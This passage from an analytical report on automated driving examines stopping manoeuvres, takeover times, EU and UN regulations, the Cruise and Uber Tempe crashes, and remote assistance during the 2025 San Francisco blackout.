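The middle column follows from simple algebra. If both vehicles start at speed v and brake equally hard, they travel the same distance while braking. The rear vehicle also travels v·τ during its reaction time τ, so it hits the front vehicle if the gap is smaller than v·τ. At 50 km/h and a reaction time of 2 seconds, it needs a gap of 28 meters. Harder braking by both vehicles does not reduce this gap. When Brettin and colleagues raised both decelerations to 6.5 m/s², with a reaction time of 1 second, the intelligent driver model still collided in 10.3% of scenes.

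If the front vehicle in the same example brakes half as hard as the vehicle behind, the required gap between them shrinks from 28 to about 7 meters. But the front vehicle's own braking distance doubles from 28 to 57 meters, and it may have to cover all of that distance with unreliable perception. The right deceleration therefore depends on what is behind the car as well as what is ahead, and a car with a working rear sensor could choose it accordingly.

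These percentages are not crash rates, because Brettin and colleagues counted many consecutive moments from the same pair of vehicles and did not model how often such stops happen or how often somebody is following closely. They also left out automatic emergency braking in the following car, which could soften or prevent many of the collisions. The highest figures come from the intelligent driver model, which its developers built to study traffic flow, and from reaction times that road designers use to cover nearly all drivers. The rows for 1 and 1.5 seconds are probably closer to an attentive driver. Even in those rows, the front vehicle was often hit while braking at 3.41 m/s², below the 4 m/s² that the EU rules permit in an ordinary MRM.

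Mathematical proofs of safety do not remove the problem. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, build on a method called responsibility-sensitive safety, which splits the claim that a maneuver is safe into two parts. The first is a proof that no collision occurs if everyone follows certain rules, and the second is an assumption that everyone does. For one car behind another, the rule is a minimum gap:

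gap = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear driver's response time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is the rear car's comfortable braking and b_max is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. With both cars at 50 km/h, ρ = 1 second, a = 0, b_min = 3.41 m/s² and b_max = 6.5 m/s², the required gap is 27 meters, or about 2 seconds. Judging by the collisions at a reaction time of 2 seconds, roughly half the scenes on the street in the drone recordings had a shorter gap, so a proof that relies on the rule would not cover them.

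### The Cruise accident

Moving out of the lane reduces the risk of being hit from behind, but it can create a worse danger. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled toward the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 meters at up to 12 km/h.

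Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and published the results in January 2024. Exponent found that the ADS had wrongly classified the accident as a side collision. Clearing the lane is reasonable after a minor knock on the side, but the car should stay where it is after a frontal collision with a pedestrian.

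One of the car's side cameras captured the woman's legs. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them, so it planned the pullover as if the space under and around the car were clear. The car made its final stop only when its diagnostics detected an abnormal wheel speed. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

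The car pulled over much as its designers intended. The harm occurred because its software was wrong about what the car had hit and where that person now was. Under the previous section's expected-loss rule and illustrative losses, a 2% chance that somebody is under the car is enough to make staying put the better choice. A real injury would warrant a far larger loss than the 100 assumed there, and stopping in a low-speed city street probably a smaller one than 2. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision.

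The EU rules, which predate the accident, do not clearly rule out the same sequence. After an accident, the ADS must aim to stop the vehicle and then aim to perform an MRM. The rules require a check of the vehicle's condition before it resumes normal operation, but not before the MRM. They also give the protection of human life the highest priority, which is surely meant to forbid moving a car with a person beneath it, but this helps only if the ADS has detected the person.

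### What the EU rules cover

The 2022 regulation applies to fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves (automated valet parking). It defines an MRM as a maneuver that stops the vehicle "in a safe condition", which it equates with the MRC. But its definition of the MRC requires no more than SAE International's, so a stop can meet the definition by reducing the risk without making it acceptable.

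A separate limit applies to risk, which the European Commission calls unreasonable if the overall level for passengers and other road users is higher than with a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This test is useful for judging a fleet but weak for judging a single stop, because a manufacturer could offset some dangerous stops with safer driving the rest of the time.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed requirements for valet parking, as a step toward lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year for that use. One provision deals with an anomalous input. If a parking car only appears to have left its ODD, for instance because of a brief error in its position, and then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue at once and has no grounds for going to an MRC. This is in effect a persistence check,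 and it makes sense in a parking area at the permitted maximum of 30 km/h, where waiting a moment for better data is far less dangerous than on a motorway.

### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems: UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. They cover similar topics but belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. GTR No. 26 also suits countries that certify vehicles differently, such as the United States.

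Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30, 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. That is later than UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which said the rules would enter into force in about a month. GTR No. 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each participating country starts its own process to bring all or part of a GTR into national law, and gives written notice if it decides that it cannot.

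Both sets of rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", and the drafters were still replacing the older wording shortly before adoption. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a May change to one of the draft's tables, from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* describes a parallel proposal for the GTR, which made the same change and confirmed a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², the figure the EU uses.

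The UN rules are less specific than the EU rules about the maneuver. According to proposed guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements establish when an ADS has to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or exactly where it stops. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be at a complete stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot, depending on the situation and the system's capabilities.

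This flexibility is useful because no single stopping place is right for both a broken driveshaft and a dirty camera. But it also lets a system with modest abilities comply by stopping in its lane, much as the Stanford essay warned. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed a partial remedy. It clarifies that automated driving features that do not rely on a person as a fallback may not meet a lower standard than those that do. After leaving the ODD, both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. The proposal does not require them to succeed, and it covers only exits from the ODD.

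### How regulators test and count these stops

Track tests can show whether a car brakes smoothly and stays in its lane, and ISO 23793-1 provides procedures for them. It is much harder to test whether the car chooses the right place to stop when its sensors disagree, because faults, roads and traffic can combine in so many ways. The UN rules therefore rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes of a March 2026 meeting in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

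This approach depends on good data from the road. Under the 2022 EU rules, the automated driving system must record when it starts a minimal risk maneuver and when it reaches a minimal risk condition, along with the reason, the position, the time to within a second and the software version. An investigator can use these data to reconstruct many stops. But satellite positions are often off by several meters, which may be too imprecise to show whether the car stopped in a traffic lane or on the shoulder. The required data also do not include an assessment of whether the stopping place was safe.

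The UN reporting rules have a similar gap. SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (April 2026) proposed revising the text on reporting an ADS that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. SAE kept the four existing descriptions of when to report such a failure. It notes in its rationale that the regulation requires no report if the vehicle reaches the condition but in an "unsafe place", a term the regulation does not define, or if conflicts occur in the process. SAE seems to point this out to keep the guidance consistent with the regulation more than to object to the gap. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the final changes from June lists amendments to the fallback requirements and data recording, but no new duty to report unsafe stopping places.

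The omission could distort the statistics. If a truck hits a car that has stopped in the middle lane, the collision should show up in the data, but the same stop may count as a success if the truck swerves in time. A regulator comparing two fleets would need to know how many of their stops were in live traffic lanes, how long the cars stayed there, and whether a better place was within reach.

Officials are still working on some of these questions. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) lists a British paper from September 2026 on open questions about mitigated risk conditions, including how to define them, how to assess risk, and what the manufacturer must record and report afterwards. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary US guidance, which may include a chapter on behavior after a crash. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway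 and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that whenever too little time remains for a person to take over, an ADS should fall back to a mitigated risk condition instead of starting to hand over control.

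## Can a driver take back control in time?

When a Level 3 car detects that its perception is no longer reliable, it signals the person in the driver's seat, who may have been watching a film, to take over. Whether the handover works depends on how long the person needs to take control and how long the car can keep driving safely.

### From the alert to stable control

A handover starts with a takeover request, which may be a sound, a message on a display, a vibration or a combination of these. The driver has to notice it, look up at the road, put down whatever they are holding, and move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They also have to work out where the other vehicles are and why the car issued the request before they can sensibly decide whether to brake, steer or stay in the lane. They may then need a few more seconds to drive steadily.

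Researchers usually measure takeover time and takeover quality. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) say that experimenters generally detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Takeover quality is how smoothly and safely the person then drives. Experimenters judge it by measures such as the strongest acceleration in the next few seconds or how close the car comes to a collision.

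A driver can take over quickly but badly. A startled driver may turn the wheel after one second without checking the next lane, which still counts as a fast takeover in the statistics.

### What the experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than this standard deviation, which measures only how much the averages differed between conditions.

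Some of the studies changed one condition and kept the rest the same, which gives the best evidence of what causes the differences.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else with hands free | +0.29 s |
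| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual alert* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

People who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, which explains the first row and means that a slow takeover can be a careful one. The average was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent, so 2.72 seconds is not a fixed human reaction time. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

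The time budget is the time between the request and the car's limit. Liang and colleagues list experiments whose recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is common, although drivers given that budget in an early experiment had a poor grasp of the situation around them. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that drivers took about 3 seconds on average whether they had 7 or 15 seconds, but still recommended 15. The extra time is useful after the driver has touched the controls. If the budget is very long, however, a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss the request as a false alarm.

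The way a driver takes control may also affect the speed and safety of the takeover. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 drivers in a simulator at 110 km/h. They had 5 seconds to take over with the pedals, a button or the steering wheel. In one scene, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane around a curve. Drivers generally took over fastest and most safely with the pedals, while those using the button were slowest and came closest to a collision. The ranking is tentative because only ten drivers tried each method in the crash scene, and all the drivers were aged 23 to 38.

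Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably test drivers already watching the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

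Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most are fairly short but a few are very long. Suppose, for example, that 95% of drivers take over in 2.3 seconds and the other 5% need 10.3 seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds, almost the same as in the meta-analysis, but a car that allows 5 seconds would give one driver in twenty too little time.

Two experiments in their review show how much this matters. In the first, drivers were talking on the phone when they received an urgent request by sound and visual message, and their mean takeover time was 2.11 seconds (standard deviation 1.08). In the second, younger drivers were reading and the situation was not urgent, and the mean was 3.61 seconds (standard deviation 1.79). The table estimates how many drivers would need longer than a given time, assuming the times follow a log-normal distribution, a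 common right-skewed curve.

| Time allowed | Too short for, phone call and urgent | Too short for, reading and not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 90% | 99% |
| 2 s | 45% | 85% |
| 5 s | 2% | 18% |
| 7 s | 0.3% | 5% |
| 10 s | 0.03% | 0.8% |

Some of the readers were slow because they did not need to hurry, so the last column overstates how many would fail in an emergency. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed curve. With a symmetrical bell curve instead, only about 0.02% of the readers would need more than 10 seconds, roughly one-fortieth as many.

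Very slow responses are probably more common than either curve predicts. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies excluded drivers who never reacted from their averages, and that a person who is asleep may not respond at all. Most of the studies also tested the same people several times, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car makes one serious request a year is closer to a first-time participant. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues say they cannot determine a safe time budget from their results.

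### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets when a car that drives itself in lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, must ask the driver to take over. This request is called a transition demand. For a foreseeable event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unexpected event or a failure, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

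The car then has to keep driving. It may slow down but generally may not stop just because it is waiting for the driver. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimal risk maneuver (MRM), in which it brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on. The MRM starts no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. The system will not drive again until someone restarts the car.

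At 100 km/h, a car that does not slow down covers 278 meters in those 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes about 7 seconds and 97 meters. After an unanswered request, the car can therefore drive itself for about another 17 seconds and 375 meters.

Ten seconds is a reasonable allowance because it is enough for nearly all the drivers in the experiments, and the automatic stop covers those who do not respond. But this only works if the car can still drive itself while it waits. In the opening example, the car can reliably perceive only the next 40 meters, which it covers in 1.4 seconds at 100 km/h. It has to start slowing immediately, without waiting to see whether the driver takes over.

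The regulation makes an exception for severe failures, after which the car may start the MRM at once. The failure of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. A car that loses one camera would therefore normally have to rely on its other sensors during the handover, which is acceptable if they cover the same part of the road.

If a collision is imminent and braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent it, the car must instead perform an emergency maneuver itself, braking as hard as necessary or swerving where appropriate. The car should not rely on the driver when only a second or two remains. According to the table above, about half the drivers on the phone would not have touched the controls after two seconds, and those who had would still have needed time to brake.

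### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road throughout. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

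| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detected an unknown object, which the software treated as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
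| 1.5 | The object became unknown again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was moving steadily across the road. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

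A classification that keeps changing is a sign of unreliable perception, and there was time to act on it. The car was 74 meters from impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. By the stopping-distance formula, a car at that speed needs about 70 meters to stop, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

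Uber deliberately included the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary maneuvers. The second gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to intervene. This was a persistence check like those described earlier, but the car took no mild action, such as braking gently, while the check ran. The operator received no alert when the suppression began. When it ended, the software was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely, so it did not attempt an emergency stop to reduce the force of the impact.

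The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision or made it less severe, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

The operator had been looking down, toward where she kept her phone, for 5 of the last 6 seconds before the crash. Over the whole drive, she had looked there for about a third of the time the car was moving. Less than five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, according to Fortune. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or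 make it less severe.

The only takeover request came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for an effective handover. Even the fastest group average takeover time in the meta-analysis was more than three times as long. Uber was relying on the operator to notice the danger without being told, which is closer to supervising a Level 2 system than to using a Level 3 system, where drivers may look away until the car alerts them to take over. The crash is therefore stronger evidence against relying on constant supervision than against a well-timed takeover request.

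### The market in late 2026

European carmakers are moving away from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Drive Pilot system in 2021, but has dropped it from the new S-Class and the revised EQS. 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Mercedes' technology chief acknowledged that the system had limited practical use. It worked mainly in motorway congestion, in good weather and daylight, and cost German buyers €5,000 to €9,000. Mercedes now plans to improve its Level 2 systems and go straight to Level 4, which it plans to offer in production cars after 2030.

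BMW does not offer Level 3 in the facelifted 7 Series either. It cites weak demand but is continuing development, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Stellantis has shelved its own system, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (凤凰网, 2026). The same article attributes the commercial problem to the manufacturer taking on part of the responsibility for driving and having to pay for backup systems and extensive testing, while customers can use the feature only occasionally.

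This retreat will not necessarily reduce how often drivers have to take over. A Level 2 driver is not guaranteed 10 seconds to take over and may get no alert at all. If the car misreads an unfamiliar scene, the driver has to notice and correct the mistake. Level 2 systems that handle city streets as well as motorways will put more drivers in that position, and drivers will find it harder to keep watching as the systems improve.

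Level 3 remains legally possible, and the UN rules adopted in June 2026 provide for it. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, the car must check that the standby person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

Under Regulation No. 157, the car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. At least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, must each have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. If they have not, the car warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. A driver who nods off could go without a warning for up to 30 seconds, and with the 10-second wait after the demand, it could take 55 seconds or more for the car to start stopping.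 That delay is tolerable while the car is driving well, but an anomaly can occur while the driver who is supposed to take over is asleep.

### Should a person be the fallback at all?

The best argument for handing over control is that people can make sense of scenes the designers did not foresee. A driver can understand a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, or see that the object ahead is an empty bag. A British proposal for guidance on the new UN rules, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would let a car with a standby driver hand over control when a road safety agent gives instructions. In Tempe, the software did not recognize a pedestrian, but an attentive person probably would have.

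A driver may not be ready to take over, because people stop paying attention when a machine usually does the job well. The Tempe operator was inattentive even though she had completed three weeks of training, was being paid to watch the road, and had a camera pointed at her. A private owner has less reason to stay alert. Driver monitoring helps, but a camera can confirm only that someone is looking at the road, not that they understand what is happening on it.

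Some of the delay is avoidable. Regulation No. 157 requires the car's built-in displays to stop showing films and other entertainment as soon as a transition demand starts. This requirement does not cover a phone in the driver's hand, and holding a device was one of the strongest causes of delay in the meta-analysis. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent.

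People may also lose driving skill if they rarely drive, but simulator sessions are too short to show what happens over years. The one-second gain on a second takeover suggests that practice helps, and Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers over inventing new kinds of alert. But as automation improves, real takeover requests become rarer, so drivers get less practice. Airline pilots have the same problem when an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly, though they train for it regularly.

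A separate problem is mode confusion, where the driver is wrong about what the car is controlling. Someone used to ordinary cruise control may expect a touch of the brake to switch the automation off. Under Regulation No. 157, a driver who brakes without holding the steering wheel overrides the car's speed control, but the system keeps steering. The driver might then believe they are in full control when they are not. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, where the driver lets go of the wheel because they wrongly think the car is steering.

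The regulation tries to prevent both. The car must show clearly whether the system is on, and switching it off must not automatically start another system that keeps steering or controlling speed. A driver who takes over with the pedals must also be holding the wheel before the system switches off. This loses some of the speed advantage that Karimi and colleagues found for the pedals, but it ensures that someone is steering. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, adds that legal responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is still driving.

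Human judgment is most useful when the car does not need it immediately. If lane markings are fading or there is fog a kilometer ahead, the car can request help early and keep driving while the person gets ready. If a camera fails suddenly in traffic, the car should slow down or stop first and request help afterwards. Stopping in a live lane has its own dangers, but once the car is moving slowly or has pulled over, the person can take half a minute to look around before deciding what to do.

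## Who helps a driverless vehicle when nobody on board can drive?

A robotaxi carries passengers but no standby driver. If it stops and its software cannot work out how to continue, a person in an office, sometimes in another city, checks the surroundings and decides what to do next. That person sees the scene mostly through the car's cameras, over a mobile phone network, and may be looking after many other cars at the same time.

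### Assisting, driving and supervising

SAE International distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle that still drives itself. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, usually with a wheel and pedals. German law adds a third role, the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a qualified person who approves maneuvers that an automated driving system (ADS) proposes and can switch the system off. EU rules use the term "remote intervention operator" for much the same job.

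| | What the person does | Who or what steers and brakes | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or marks points for the car to follow | The ADS | The ADS has to manage without advice |
| Remote driving | Drives | The person | Nobody drives until a system on board reacts |
| Technical supervision | Approves or selects a maneuver, or switches the ADS off | The ADS | The ADS has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition (MRC) |

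An assistant who places a dozen points around a parked truck for the car to follow is doing something close to steering, but the automated driving system (ADS) still brakes if a child runs out in front of the car.

### One request, from the car to the operator and back

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, says in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat intersections where the traffic lights have lost power as four-way stops, but occasionally request a "confirmation check" from a person before going on.

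A driverless car might stop at the line while pedestrians cross in every direction. If its software cannot determine whose turn it is, it sends a question with its camera images, and the request waits until a remote operator is free. The operator has to work out where the car is, what is moving around it and whether the passengers are all right, which takes time because they were just looking at a different street. They use a mouse and keyboard to confirm that the car may go or to mark a path for it. The automated driving system (ADS) compares the answer with what its sensors detect and drives off if the way is clear.

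This last check is the main safety advantage of assistance over remote driving. If the answer arrives three seconds late and a cyclist has appeared in the meantime, the car can still wait. But the check can also leave the car stuck. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the possibility that the car's software rejects everything the assistant can recommend. The check also offers little protection if the car misreads the scene and the assistant wrongly agrees with it, because the approval lets the car move when it would otherwise have stayed still.

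### Why a remote person cannot be the emergency driver

The time a remote operator needs to take over is a larger problem than the delay on the radio link. Brettin and colleagues mention 250 milliseconds as an example of a latency limit, and a car at 100 km/h covers 7 meters in that time. In the experiments described earlier, drivers sitting in the car needed an average of 2.7 seconds to take over, during which a car at the same speed travels 75 meters. A remote operator starts with a poorer view and cannot feel the car's motion. If the operator is busy with another car for a minute, the waiting car travels almost 1.7 kilometers at that speed.

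The operator also depends on the equipment that may have caused the alarm. If mud covers the front camera, it blocks the operator's view from that camera too. In *Automated vehicles*, an analysis of what happens after an automated car stops, Kröger and Brettin (2026) count this among the limits of remote help, since the car's own sensors remain the primary source of data even when it is stationary. The operator may have to rely on passengers or on somebody sent to the scene.

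Kröger and Brettin also consider mistakes by human operators "rather likely", though they expect experience to reduce them. An operator may have little to do for an hour and then suddenly face a complicated situation, possibly involving several cars and at the end of a night shift.

Remote driving is still possible as a normal service, where one person drives one car from the start of the trip and is already paying attention when something goes wrong. But a car that drives itself can't depend on a remote driver to take over in the last two seconds. It has to get through the emergency alone and request help afterwards.

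### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Most writing on minimal risk maneuvers (MRMs) ends when the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin start there. They list 27 reasons why a privately owned automated car might perform an MRM, in three groups:

- failures within the operational design domain (ODD), such as a crash, a sensor fault, a lost radio connection, flash ice or a heavily soiled road;
- reaching the limits of the ODD;
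- events the designers did not consider, including passengers who behave badly.

An anomalous input doesn't fit neatly into this list. A sensor hardware fault belongs to the first group, but the second includes "no reliable information" from the sensors, so mud on a lens could go in either. The choice matters because the operator needs to know whether the equipment works again after a fault, but whether conditions such as fog have cleared after an ODD exit.

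The operator then has three choices: send the car back into traffic, leave it where it is, or have it "limp" at reduced capability to a better place, such as the shoulder, the next exit or a car park.

A car stopped in a motorway lane has the strongest reason to move, but Kröger and Brettin describe how moving it can make things worse. The connection may fail halfway, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have adjusted to a stationary obstacle may be confused when it starts to move. A car on the hard shoulder often has more reason to stay where it is. If heavy rain stopped the car, it still has to rejoin fast traffic after the rain has passed. Accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², it takes 14 seconds to reach 100 km/h and covers 193 meters, while a truck behind it at a steady 100 km/h covers 386. If the car pulls straight into the lane, it therefore needs a gap of at least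 193 meters, which the operator has to judge through the car's rear sensors. Leaving the car on the shoulder and sending a recovery crew may be safer, even when nothing is wrong with the car any more.

City streets are more forgiving, because speeds are lower and drivers there are used to stopped vehicles.

To see how such decisions might unfold, Kröger and Brettin took five of the causes and built "scenario trees" that branch on yes-or-no questions, such as whether backup power is available. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable people. In most branches the car could reach an MRC, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, which adds to the operator's responsibility. The trees include no probabilities,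 so they show that these outcomes are conceivable but not how common they would be.

The rules give the operator little guidance. Under EU rules, a vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition (MRC) only when the cause is gone, which covers temporary causes such as a rain shower. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed procedure in the EU, German, Swiss or US requirements, or in the main safety standards, for when the cause persists or when the car has lost some backup equipment but still drives. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual.

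An operator could therefore have to choose between leaving the car in a dangerous place and moving it dangerously, both of which are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that manufacturers restrict the operational design domain to places where a minimal risk manoeuvre can end at an acceptable level of risk. This is the right principle, but taken literally, it would exclude long bridges, tunnels and any busy motorway without a shoulder. Their milder suggestion is to let the car travel somewhat further before it stops, which works only if its perception is good enough for the extra distance.

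They also consider having the ADS do more itself, such as checking its own health and planning how to drive off. ISO 23793-1, the standard on MRMs, however, requires human interaction before a car resumes operation. A human check seems sensible for a single car with a doubtful sensor, but if hundreds of cars stop within an hour, they all have to wait for a person.

### When the connection drops outside the ODD

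Developers often present remote help as a way to extend a car's ODD. Brettin and colleagues describe the usual example, in which an automated car reaches a construction site it cannot handle, an operator guides it through, and the ADS resumes control on the other side.

If the connection fails in the middle of the site, the operator can no longer reach the car. The ADS is still on board, but the car needed an operator because the ADS was not designed for construction sites. Nobody can rely on it to find a safe stopping place among cones and workers. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state. The car might stop safely, brake hard in front of a truck or hit somebody.

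Better networks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A car can carry several modems, but its manufacturer doesn't control the network's antennas or how many other people are using them. Some researchers propose choosing routes with good coverage. Others propose a "free corridor", a strip of road ahead that must stay clear so the car can brake in it if the link fails. The collision simulations in the discussion of stopping showed that braking in a straight line is a poor substitute.

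Brettin and colleagues propose a "Teleoperation ODD", in which an operator may drive or assist the car only where the car's dedicated MRM system can work without any connection. That system only has to detect nearby people and vehicles and stop without hitting them, which is a smaller task than finding a way through the construction site. A lost connection would then be an inconvenience, and engineers would not have to prove that a mobile network meets the reliability targets for safety-critical car parts.

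The drawback is that remote help no longer extends the ODD without limit. The operator is not allowed to take the car anywhere the dedicated system cannot cope, except perhaps in rare cases such as a rescue from a natural disaster. The construction site also remains difficult for the dedicated system, for the same reasons it was difficult for the ADS. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a worked use case but have not tested it on a road, so it is still unclear how much smaller the task is.

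Brettin and colleagues' argument is strongest for remote driving, because with remote assistance the ADS still perceives the road and can usually at least brake for an obstacle when the advice stops. But they apply the same rule to both, and note that companies' public descriptions don't make clear how their cars behave in these situations.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, by the company's count, and coped well at first. Waymo product director Chinmay Jain testified that the trouble built up as the outage lasted into the evening and more cars sent requests for confirmation, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

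Operators could not keep up with the cars' requests for help, and cars stayed stopped in intersections and traffic lanes until operators responded. One passenger told Fortune (2025) that people were crossing everywhere and the car did not seem to know what to do. After trying to reach customer support for about three minutes, he got out and walked.

Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 crossings at dark signals, although some of the stops may have happened elsewhere. Fire trucks and buses were stuck behind the cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had told the state utilities commission in January that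 stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

The phone line for emergency services failed in the same way as the cars' requests. The city's emergency department called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At the hearing, Waymo apologized and agreed with the city that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

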